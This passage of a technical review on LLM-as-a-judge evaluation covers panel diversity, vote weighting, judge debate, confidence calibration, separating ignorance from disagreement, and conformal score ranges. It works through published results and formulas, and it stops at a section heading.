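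Choosing a panel's members well seems to matter more than adding members. On MNLI, a majority vote of all 32 judges was right on 68.6% of items, compared with 72.0% for the best single judge and 73.3% for the five most accurate judges together. Picking judges from different companies was a poor substitute for measuring their errors. Panels of nine with one judge per company were no more diverse than random panels of nine on MNLI, and only slightly more diverse on SNLI and AlphaNLI.

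A developer with few human labels can also keep the whole panel and use the labels to learn how much to trust its votes. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that this usually produced better probabilities than dropping the least accurate judges. Like the search, it found that individual accuracy is a poor basis for deciding which judges to remove.

### Weighting votes without human labels

Dawid–Skene weighting commonly starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as its true label. The method then counts how often each judge gives each verdict for each supposed true label, which produces a table of error rates for every judge. From these tables it recalculates the probability of each possible label for each item:

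$$P(y = c \mid v_1, \dots, v_k) \propto \pi_c \prod_{j=1}^{k} \theta_j(v_j \mid c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is how common label $c$ is overall, and $\theta_j(v_j \mid c)$ is the estimated probability that judge $j$ gives verdict $v_j$ when the true label is $c$. The new probabilities replace the majority verdicts, and the two steps repeat until the results stop changing. This gives reliable judges more weight. With two equally common labels, one judge that is right 90% of the time outweighs five agreeing judges that are each right 60% of the time, because the one judge multiplies the odds by 9 and the five together multiply them by $1.5^5 = 7.6$.

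Dawid–Skene assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true label is known. It must also assume that the judges are right more often than wrong, since otherwise it could swap the meanings of the labels. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that LLM judges break the independence assumption because they share training data, architectures and prompt templates. For example, if three of five judges always prefer the longer answer, the method gives them more weight. *AGORA* (2026), a newer weighting method, needs several times fewer items than Dawid–Skene to reach the same accuracy, but it also inherits any bias that all the judges share.

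In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate quality from shared bias. Their model assumes that a few hidden factors influence the judges' scores. One is quality, and the others are confounders, such as length, that raise or lower many judges' scores together. The method first computes how each pair of judges' scores vary together when the other judges' scores are held fixed. It then splits this pattern into a sparse part, for direct links between particular judges, and a part that a few hidden factors can explain.

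The next step depends on the kind of score. For numerical scores, one version of CARE extracts the main hidden factors, picks one to represent quality and weights each judge by its connection to that factor. For good-or-bad verdicts, another version divides the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It estimates the typical scores for good and bad answers, with and without the confounder, from how the groups' scores vary together. It then calculates the probability that each answer is good.

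The mathematics can find hidden factors but cannot determine which one is quality. By default, CARE treats the factor with the strongest shared influence on the judges as quality, which is wrong if the judges respond more strongly to length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when that assumption is doubtful, or choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly. The second option cannot expose a bias that all the judges share equally. If every judge's score depends only on quality plus half the length, the two always appear as one factor, and no analysis of the scores can separate them.

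The 2025 version of CARE reported reducing error by up to 25%, and the 2026 version by up to 26.8%. The 26.8% reduction is relative to a majority vote on one dataset, UltraFeedback; relative to a plain average of the judges' scores there, the reduction was 9%. Across six datasets with numerical scores, CARE's error was 3% to 25% lower than that of the best competing method on each. On six datasets of verdicts and preferences, the CARE variant for good-or-bad verdicts beat every competing method on five. Dawid–Skene was much less dependable. On one set of preferences, it was right 55.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the majority vote and 77.9% for CARE.

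These gains do not necessarily contradict Kohli's finding that stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. Kohli argued that CARE would face the same limit but did not test it, and the two studies used different judges. Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, that gave graded scores, while Kohli used nine much stronger models that each gave one label. Graded scores contain more information than labels, and weighting helps more when judges differ widely in reliability. CARE's results therefore show that weighting can help a panel of small judges, but they are weak evidence that it would help a panel of the strongest models.

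### Judges that discuss before they vote

Discussion might help if one judge notices something the others missed. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested both voting and debate with small judges that checked answers against a reference. They formed all ten three-judge panels from their five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4.

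In the debates, three judges first gave separate verdicts, then criticised each other's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. The best debate between different models was right 84.5% of the time, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge with a confident wrong verdict can persuade one that was right. Some of the loss could also come from weaker members outvoting the strongest, which can happen without discussion. Debates between copies of one model mostly avoid this problem, but they lost accuracy too. Three copies of Phi-4-mini scored 0.7 points below a single copy.

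Discussion can also hide useful disagreement. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) tracked a panel's votes during debate and reported that a single round erased the disagreement needed for later checks. A split vote is a sign to developers that a verdict may be wrong, as it was in Kohli's panel, so a panel that becomes unanimous without new information is less useful. The paper also cites an earlier experiment that attributed most of the gains from debate to the final vote.

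People may benefit more from discussion than weaker AI models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested discussion in panels of three and seven judges, some starting with a correct majority and others with a mistaken one. Its result for weaker models leaves open whether the strongest judges can correct a mistaken majority.

Evidence on discussion from tasks other than judging is also discouraging. In *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026), models discussed 270 questions and produced a joint answer. Selecting the best answer from a pool had a win rate of 82.5%, compared with 13.8% for the best of three discussion methods. Overall, there is little sign that discussion adds information when all the judges have seen the same material. It may be more useful when one judge has run the code or found a source that the others lack, but these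 experiments are not evidence for that.

### What a better panel would need

A better panel needs members whose errors differ, which may require different training or a different method of judging. Training can change a judge even within one model family. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, Phi-4 was the best of 16 judges at right-or-wrong verdicts but ranked ninth at scoring conversations, measured against the scores of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, which has the same base model with extra training in reasoning, ranked first on that second task.

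However, judges that use different methods can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared LLM judges with a cheaper kind of automatic judge. On all seven sets of graded answers, the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels, even when the LLM judges reasoned for longer. Zhao and colleagues had more success with short programs that check features such as structure and readability. They had GPT-4o write 30 such programs and added them to a panel one at a time, using labelled items to choose the most helpful program at each step. The panel's error was lowest with eight programs.

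A developer needs labelled items to check that the members' errors differ. Measuring how much the errors overlap takes relatively few labels. Kohli's estimate of effective votes for a nine-judge panel settled after about 200 items. If new members halved that panel's mean error correlation, from 0.39 to 0.20, its effective votes would rise from 2.2 to 3.5. Confirming that a new panel is more accurate takes more labels. If the old and new panels differ in correctness on 5% of items, a developer needs about 2,000 labelled items, none of them used to choose the panel, to distinguish a one-point gain from chance.

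## Measuring a judge's confidence and separating ignorance from disagreement

Even a well-chosen panel makes mistakes, so developers also need to know which verdicts to doubt. A confidence score helps only if verdicts with higher scores are right more often.

### Calibration error

Suppose a judge gives five verdicts with 90% confidence and five with 80%, and a developer compares all ten with reference labels:

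| Confidence | Verdicts | Agree with reference label | Agreement rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 20 points |

The calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the verdicts:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{agreement}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. This judge's calibration error is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 15$ points, all of it from overconfidence. Real scores take many values, so researchers sort them into ranges such as 80–90%. The measured error depends partly on how wide those ranges are, as Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibrating LLM Judges*.

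A low calibration error does not make the scores useful. If the judge had given all ten verdicts 70% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores would not show which verdicts to check. Researchers therefore also use other measures, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0. Lower is better, and a judge that always gives 50% scores 0.25. The judge in the table scores 0.225, while a constant 70% would score 0.21. Replacing 90% with 80% and 80% with 60% would lower the judge's score to 0.20.

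The other measure, error ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 62% for the judge in the table and 50% for a judge with constant confidence. Replacing the two scores with 80% and 60% leaves it at 62%, because the order of the verdicts stays the same. Adjusting the scores this way can therefore fix poor calibration but not poor error ranking.

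### Where confidence scores come from

When a judge is about to write "A" or "B", the probabilities of those two tokens (words or pieces of words) can serve as its confidence. When it is about to write a score, the probabilities of the score tokens form a distribution over the possible scores. Developers can use these probabilities only if the model's provider releases them, and providers have become less willing to do so. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI returned the top 20 token probabilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only five, and only in some configurations, for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

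Two other signals work with any judge. A developer can ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, which takes almost no extra computation, or can repeat the call, reword the prompt or swap the order of the answers and count how often the verdicts agree. Simulated Annotators, a method for deciding when a judge should abstain, has one judge imitate several people and measures how often their verdicts agree.

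A fourth signal requires access to the model's internals. Radharapu and colleagues trained a probe, a linear model that uses the judge's activations at its last token to predict whether the verdict is right. They tested it on open models, including a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters. On JudgeBench, the Llama judge's calibration error was 7.7 points with the probe, compared with 14.5 for stated confidence and 24.3 for agreement among ten calls. On the easier RewardBench, the error was 6.7 points with the probe and 4.5 for stated confidence, because the probe gave too little confidence to verdicts that were mostly right.

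### Using the mean of the score distribution

Suppose a judge is 60% likely to give one answer a 7 and 40% likely to give it a 6. For a second answer, the judge is 60% likely to give a 7 and 40% likely to give an 8. The answers tie if we compare their most likely scores, which are both 7, but the second wins if we compare their mean scores, which are 6.6 and 7.4.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared taking the mean of a judge's score distribution with taking its mode, using GPT-4o and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each answer separately and without written reasoning, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

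Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties, which otherwise earned half credit. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and using the mean gave the right answer on 72% of those. Breaking these ties added $0.17 \times (72 - 50) = 3.7$ of the 4.0 points gained. When GPT-4o compared two answers side by side, using the mean added only 0.8 points.

Wang and colleagues also found that written reasoning narrowed the score distribution. On a scale of 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Once a model has written an argument for a 7, it is very likely to give a 7, so the distribution no longer reflects its earlier uncertainty. When the judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. These were 2024 models, however, and the method needs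 token probabilities. If a model does not return them, a developer can approximate the mean by averaging repeated calls, as Lail and Markham did.

### How well calibrated current judges are

Hsiao measured the confidence that ten leading closed models, released between 2024 and early 2026, stated when judging whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources. With a standard prompt, calibration error ranged from 8.0 points for GPT-4o to 17.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models were not clearly better, with errors of 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 13.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

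Warning the judge in the prompt that it had been overconfident in the past cut calibration error by an average of 3.6 points for the newer models and 4.5 for the older ones. Asking the judge to argue both sides before deciding made almost no difference to calibration. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's error fell from 9.1 to 3.3 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 13.1 to 11.2. The newer models kept their accuracy, while the older ones lost 1.8 points on average.

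Hsiao argues that stated confidence is now a better signal than token probabilities. When experts disagreed about a summary's rating, stated confidence held up better for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but not for earlier GPT models. The evidence is limited, covering only four models and three kinds of rating. The two prompts also differed, since one was for a rating and the other was for a true-or-false verdict with a confidence.

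In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. They mainly studied JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only label probabilities, but also asked 14 language models for a verdict and a probability for each label. Most of the reasoning models ran at low effort.

| Judge | Calibration error, RewardBench | Calibration error, JudgeBench | Calibration error, HaluEval | Error ranking, JudgeBench |
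|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 points | 14 points | 11 points | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 points | 6 points | 8 points | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 point | 7 points | 10 points | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 points | 2 points | 10 points | 91% |

All four were well calibrated on RewardBench. The difference between old and new models appeared on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. Similarly, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones.

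Gemini 3.1 Pro had a moderate calibration error on JudgeBench but poor error ranking, partly because it often assigned high confidence to verdicts that depended on the order of the answers. Across RewardBench and JudgeBench, it reversed 77 verdicts when the answers swapped places, and 40 of those had at least 90% confidence. None of GPT-6 Astra's 23 reversed verdicts did. Averaging the probabilities from both orders raised Gemini's error ranking on the combined pairs from 82% to about 90%.

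The high figures for HaluEval, which tests whether an answer is supported by given evidence, may be due more to the dataset than to the judges. Li, Miao and colleagues rechecked disputed labels among 240 of its answers and changed 28. GPT-6 Astra's calibration error on those answers fell from 12.3 points to 1.0. The check favoured the judges, since it covered every answer where GPT-6 Astra or JEV disagreed with the label but only six where both agreed with it. Even so, errors in the reference labels can make a well-calibrated judge look overconfident.

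Judges did much worse when they had nothing to check an answer against. GPT-5.4 judged 200 chatbot responses, half of which contained false claims according to earlier human labels. It was right 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 96%. Some of those labels may be wrong, but errors would have to be very common to explain the 40-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

It is unclear whether longer reasoning improves a judge's calibration. In Hsiao's experiment, adding written reasoning to the overconfidence warning made no significant difference. Results from tasks other than judging are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions and found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident.

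Reasoning's effect on calibration may depend on how confidence is measured. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, reasoning usually worsened the calibration of token probabilities, but it improved the calibration of agreement between repeated answers in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. This may be because, as Wang and colleagues' result suggests, reasoning removes uncertainty from the final token even though separate attempts can still reach different answers. To settle this for judges, researchers would need to run a current model at several effort levels on the same labelled verdicts.

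### Correcting confidence scores

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a number $T$ chosen on a calibration set. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, and 80% becomes 67%. A $T$ below 1 makes the scores more extreme.

A correction that helps on one task can do harm on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this with eight small judges and eight tasks in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Platt scaling, which rescales the log-odds and shifts them by a constant, made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases when it was fitted on one task and applied to another. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task made it worse in only 9%. But the judges' original scores were so poor that any move towards 50% helped. Their average Brier score started at 0.414, and temperature scaling with the 16 labels brought it to about 0.24, hardly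 better than always giving 50%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one frontier judge in the study, started at 0.232. Platt scaling worsened its score by 0.052 on average when fitted on another task, and improved it by 0.052 when fitted on 16 labels from the new task. Correcting a judge with a small calibration set can still make its probabilities worse if it is already well calibrated. Li, Miao and colleagues fitted temperatures for JEV on 32 to 64 labels per task, which improved its probabilities on HaluEval but made them slightly worse on RewardBench and JudgeBench. Conformal methods, which turn a judge's scores into ranges with guaranteed coverage, also need calibration items that resemble the new ones.

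### Two items that both look 50/50

Even a well-calibrated 50% can mean two different things. Suppose 100 people have rated one summary, and half of them accepted it. Nobody has rated a second summary, and the judge has no useful information about it, so it also gives it a 50% chance of being accepted. Another rating of the first summary would add almost no information, but a rating of the second could be very informative, because nearly everyone might turn out to accept it.

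The first summary's uncertainty is almost entirely disagreement (aleatoric), while the second's is partly ignorance (epistemic). A developer with a limited budget for expert labels should spend it on the second summary, but a confidence score of 50% does not distinguish between them.

Ryan Lail's *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* separates ignorance from disagreement with a model that combines the judge's prediction with any human labels. The judge first predicts how people would divide among the labels, for example 70% "entailment", 20% "neutral" and 10% "contradiction". The model counts this prediction as a certain number of human labels, called trust. With a trust of 5, the prediction counts as 3.5 "entailment" labels, 1 "neutral" and 0.5 "contradiction". If five people then label the item, one choosing "entailment" and four "neutral", the totals become 4.5, 5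 and 0.5, and the new estimate is 45%, 50% and 5%.

In symbols, $\hat q$ is the judge's prediction, $\lambda$ the trust, $c$ the counts of human labels and $n$ their number. The unknown true split $p$ follows a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible splits that becomes narrower as its parameters grow:

$$p \mid c \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\lambda \hat q + c), \qquad m = \frac{\lambda \hat q + c}{\lambda + n}$$

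Here $m$ is the estimated split. Trust can differ between items, so a regression predicts the logarithm of trust from features such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how closely the item resembles items people have already labelled. The regression is fitted to make the existing human labels as probable as possible, so it needs no further calls to the judge.

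The total uncertainty about the next label is the entropy of the estimated split, $H(m)$. Entropy is zero when everyone is certain to give the same label and one bit when two labels are equally likely. It divides exactly into two terms:

$$H(m) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p) \mid c]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{I(y; p \mid c)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

The first term is the average disagreement over all the splits that are still plausible. The second is the mutual information between the next label $y$ and the true split, which measures how much that label is expected to reveal. If the judge's even prediction has a trust of 2 for both summaries, the terms are:

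| | Total | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ratings, split evenly | 1.00 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
| No ratings | 1.00 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

The disagreement term is large even for the unrated summary, because most plausible splits involve some disagreement. But under this model, one more label is expected to reduce the squared error of the estimate by $(1 - \sum_j m_j^2)/(\lambda + n + 1)^2$, which is about 1,200 times larger for the unrated summary. If every item had the same total evidence $\lambda + n$, ranking items by total uncertainty would give nearly the same order as ranking them by ignorance.

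### Tests on dice and on human disagreement

Lail first tested the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 simulated three-sided dice whose true probabilities were known exactly. Each roll stood in for one person's label. The judge read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would split among the three sides. The descriptions gave anywhere from no information to strong information about the die's bias, and the judge also saw up to ten rolls.

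The judge's stated confidence was close to useless as a guide to its accuracy. It averaged 90.9 out of 100 when the judge had no information and 0.4 when the description said only that the die was weighted, although the predictions were about equally far off. With strong information, the predictions were almost perfect, but confidence averaged only 14.8. The 90.9 may be reasonable, because a judge that knows nothing about a die can still be confident that an even split is the best guess, but that would not explain the low confidence in almost perfect predictions.

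The model did separate ignorance from disagreement. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with true disagreement, while estimated disagreement had correlations of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with true disagreement. Estimated ignorance tracked the error only somewhat better than total uncertainty, which had a correlation of 0.57 with it. Lail also gave the regression an unusually useful input, the informativeness of each description.

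The second test used ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. The judge's stated confidence averaged 90.3, but its predicted splits were about three times as far from the human ones as random variation in the labels would explain. The model saw between zero and ten labels per item. Several methods then each chose 10% of the items to receive more labels, and Lail measured how much closer the estimates moved to a separate set of human labels. The differences between estimated and actual shares, added up over the chosen items, fell by these amounts:

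| How the method chose items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| At random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But that result came from one of three versions of the method. The version Lail had planned as the main test removed 12.7 units of error, and its advantage over total uncertainty could have been due to chance.

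Choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well as choosing by estimated ignorance, because the regression gave almost every prediction the same trust, equivalent to about five labels. With trust nearly constant, ignorance depended mainly on how many labels an item already had. The sentence pairs are all short and similar, so the judge was about equally familiar with them all.

A decisive test needs items that differ in how well the judge knows the subject, each with enough human labels to show how people really divide on it. Lail reports that no public dataset has both. HelpSteer2, one of the datasets that Hsiao used, covers subjects from coding to creative writing but has only three to five ratings per item. With four ratings, an item that divides people evenly will look unanimous one time in eight. Until a suitable dataset exists, counting labels is the simpler choice for a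 developer whose items already have different numbers of them. Counting doesn't help when none of the items has any labels, which is where a good estimate of the judge's ignorance would be most useful.

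## Score ranges with guaranteed coverage

Confidence scores come with no guarantee, even after correction, but conformal prediction offers a limited one. It turns a judge's score, such as 4 out of 5, into a range, such as 3 to 5, that contains the reference label with a probability the developer chooses in advance. Researchers apply it to LLM judges in a form called split conformal prediction, which dates from 2002. This form assumes nothing about how the judge makes errors, but it needs a calibration set that is exchangeable with the new items.

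### From past errors to a range

Suppose that ten people have scored each of 20 summaries from 1 to 5, and that a judge has scored the same summaries. A summary's residual is the distance between the judge's score and the average human score. Here are the 20 residuals, from smallest to largest:

0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.4

The developer wants 90% coverage. Split conformal prediction takes 90% of 21, one more than the number of residuals, and rounds the result, 18.9, up to 19. The margin is therefore the 19th residual, 1.6. Taking 90% of 20 would give the 18th residual, 1.3, which is too small to guarantee 90% coverage. If the judge gives a new summary a 3, the range is 1.4 to 4.6. If it gives a 4, the range is 2.4 to 5.6, which is shortened to 2.4 to 5 because the scale ends at 5.

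The calculation uses 21 because it counts the new summary, whose residual is not yet known. If the new summary is exchangeable with the 20 old ones, its residual is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 21, with ties broken at random. It therefore has a 19/21 chance, or 90.5%, of being among the 19 smallest, in which case the range contains the human score. A margin of 1.3 would guarantee only 18/21, or 85.7%. If the new summaries are harder for the judge than the old ones, they are not exchangeable with them, so their residuals will be among the largest too often and coverage will fall below 90%.

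In general, let $n$ be the number of calibration items, $\hat{y}$ the judge's score for a new item $x$, and $\alpha$ the share of misses that the developer will accept. The margin $\hat{q}$ is the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest residual, and the range is

$$C(x) = [\hat{y} - \hat{q},\ \hat{y} + \hat{q}]$$

If the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, the human score $y$ satisfies

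$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper bound also requires that no two residuals are equal. The lower bound holds for any judge, because a poor judge's large residuals produce wide ranges. With fewer than nine calibration items, a 90% guarantee requires a range that covers the whole scale.

The guaranteed probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new items. A developer who happens to draw 20 easy summaries will get a margin that is too small. True coverage varies between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points for sets of 20 items and about 1 point for sets of 1,000.

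### Ranges for judges that give ratings

In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Sheng, Liu and colleagues compared nine conformal methods on judges that rate text. They used 1,600 news summaries from SummEval and 1,400 dialogue summaries from DialSumm. Three people had scored each summary for consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. They also used four sets of about 200 reasoning problems each. They calibrated on half of each dataset, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

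They concluded that a method called R2CCP best balanced coverage and width. It starts from the probabilities the judge gives the five score tokens, which not every provider releases. A small neural network trained on human labels turns these probabilities into a distribution over possible human scores. The calibration step then sets how probable a score must be to enter the range. Unlike a range with a fixed margin, this range can move away from the judge's own score and vary in width between items.

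*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) extended the approach to panels. Each judge produces a range, and the method averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately, giving more weight to judges that have agreed with the rest in the past. It then measures, on a separate set of labelled items, how far human scores fall outside the merged range, and adjusts the range by the corrected quantile of those distances. The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument and holds even if all the judges make the same mistakes, though such mistakes make the range wider.

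The table gives the average width of the R2CCP ranges, with coverage in brackets. The target coverage is 90%, and the whole scale has a width of 4.

| | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | Qwen2.5-72B | Three judges combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, consistency | 0.69 (90.9%) | 0.69 (90.4%) | 0.61 (90.7%) | 0.66 (90.7%) |
| News summaries, fluency | 0.92 (89.4%) | 0.89 (90.1%) | 0.95 (90.2%) | 0.92 (90.0%) |
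| News summaries, coherence | 2.62 (89.6%) | 2.30 (90.1%) | 2.44 (89.5%) | 2.44 (89.8%) |
| Reasoning, CosmosQA | 2.96 (85.9%) | 2.94 (87.0%) | 2.90 (85.3%) | 2.93 (86.0%) |
| Reasoning, GSM8K | 2.15 (85.1%) | 1.88 (85.3%) | 2.00 (86.7%) | 1.97 (85.9%) |

Coverage was close to the target on summaries but fell short on reasoning. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning datasets were too small, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the theorem holds on average for a calibration set of any size. The method could fall short if it fits its network on the same items it uses to set the threshold. A network makes smaller errors on items it has learned from than on new ones, especially when it has few to learn from, so the threshold would be too low. Using separate labelled items for fitting and calibration would fix this. Sheng and colleagues also moved the ends of each range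 to the nearest score that people could have given, which raised coverage on the reasoning sets to between 87% and 92% with little change in width.

They also compared the judges with a human rater by putting a fixed margin around one randomly chosen rater's score to predict the average of all three raters' scores. For coherence, the human range was 2.00 wide and GPT-4o mini's was 2.65. For the other three criteria, GPT-4o mini's ranges were slightly narrower or about the same. The comparison is not quite even, because the rater's own score makes up a third of the average, while the judge benefited from a fitted correction.

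The results for the combined judges are hard to reconcile with the method. Their coverage and width are almost exactly the averages of the three single-judge results. The final calibration step should bring coverage to at least 90% regardless of the earlier ranges, yet with another of the conformal methods, combined coverage on the reasoning sets was only 71% to 79%. The single-judge figures are also identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, although Liu describes a smaller calibration set. The theorem for combined ranges still holds, but these figures are poor evidence that combining judges improves the ranges.

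Combining judges brought no benefit in a test with judges that can also see images. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave R2CCP the score probabilities of three such judges at once. The ranges had an average width of 3.14, compared with 2.85 when R2CCP used only the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Valid but useless ranges

Giving every summary the range "1 to 5" guarantees 100% coverage without a judge. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, show how close the ranges from real judges can come to this. They had four judges score 240 summaries, written by eight systems for 30 SummEval documents, on the four criteria. They rounded the average human scores to whole numbers and used the simple method with a fixed margin, so that each range became a set of whole scores. The results are averages over 20 random splits, with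 half of the summaries used for calibration in each.

Coverage met the 90% target in all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, ranging from 92.8% to 100%. The table gives the average number of scores in a set, out of a possible five.

| | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
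| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

For fluency and consistency, most sets included all five scores. Even for relevance, a typical set contained three. The sets are wide partly because the margin is rounded to whole points. For Llama's fluency scores, targets of 80%, 85% and 90% all produced the same sets, with 96.7% coverage.

Gupta and Kumar interpret the wide sets as correctly showing that these judges cannot grade fluency or consistency. But Sheng and colleagues got ranges only 0.92 wide for fluency from one of the same judges, GPT-4o mini, on the same dataset. The judge's raw fluency scores were off by almost two points on average, while the midpoints of the calibrated ranges were off by half a point. Much of the error was therefore judge bias, which a model fitted to human labels can remove. This may explain the narrower ranges,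 since a fixed margin around the raw score has to extend in both directions to cover an error that is mostly in one direction.

A narrow range does not prove that the judge is good. Nearly all SummEval summaries are fluent, so a fixed range near the top of the scale would contain most human fluency scores even without a judge. To measure what a judge adds, a developer can compare the judge's ranges with the narrowest fixed range that has the same coverage.

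All these judges date from 2024 or early 2025. A stronger judge could have narrower ranges, but disagreement among people limits how narrow they can get, particularly when each reference label comes from only one person.

### Width as a warning of errors

Gupta and Kumar also propose that the width of a set shows how reliable a judge is on a single item. They recommend accepting a score if its set contains at most two scores, and considering human annotation if it contains all five. Their main evidence is a rank correlation of 0.576 between set width and the size of the judge's error, across 1,918 observations from all judges and criteria.

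However, their method uses one margin for each judge and criterion. Within such a combination, the width depends only on the judge's score, because it changes only where the ends of the scale cut the set off:

| Margin | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 points | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 points | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Two summaries scored 3 get equally wide sets, even if one is harder to judge. With a margin of 2 points, the rule for requesting human annotation selects exactly the summaries the judge scored 3. With a margin of 1 point, the rule for accepting a score selects those scored 1 or 5.

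The pooled correlation mostly reflects differences between criteria and judges. Where a judge makes large errors, the calibration step sets a large margin, which produces wide sets. Suppose every relevance set contains three scores and the average error for relevance is half a point, while every fluency set contains five scores and the average error for fluency is two points. The pooled correlation would be strong, even though width could not show which fluency scores were more accurate.

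When Gupta and Kumar separated the criteria, the correlation fell to 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. These figures still combine four judges. Of the eight correlations they report for single judges on coherence and consistency, seven lie between −0.03 and 0.25, and the other is Qwen's 0.65 for consistency. Qwen's figure may be high because people gave most summaries high marks, so a middling score from the judge meant both a wide set and a large error.

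They also found that different judges tended to have wide sets for the same documents, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on three of the criteria, and concluded that width measures a document's difficulty. But two judges that both give a summary a 3 will both have wide sets for it, so the correlation may only reflect similar scores. The widths are useful for deciding which criteria to trust a judge on, but not which items.

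R2CCP avoids this limitation because its widths can vary with the judge's uncertainty about each item, though in practice they may hardly do so. Kumar and colleagues tested it on 5,717 answers to questions about images, each scored by one person. With LLaVA-Critic, a 7-billion-parameter judge, the ranges had an average width of 2.98 when the judge's score was exactly right and 2.89 when it was wrong by four points. After they moved the ends of the ranges to whole scores, 69% of the ranges spanned more than three quarters of the scale.

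The same judge and method gave score ranges with an average width of only 0.68 on a dataset of image captions. Kumar and colleagues attribute the narrower ranges to a clearer task and to labels that average several people's scores. Because both differed, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Average coverage and coverage for each item

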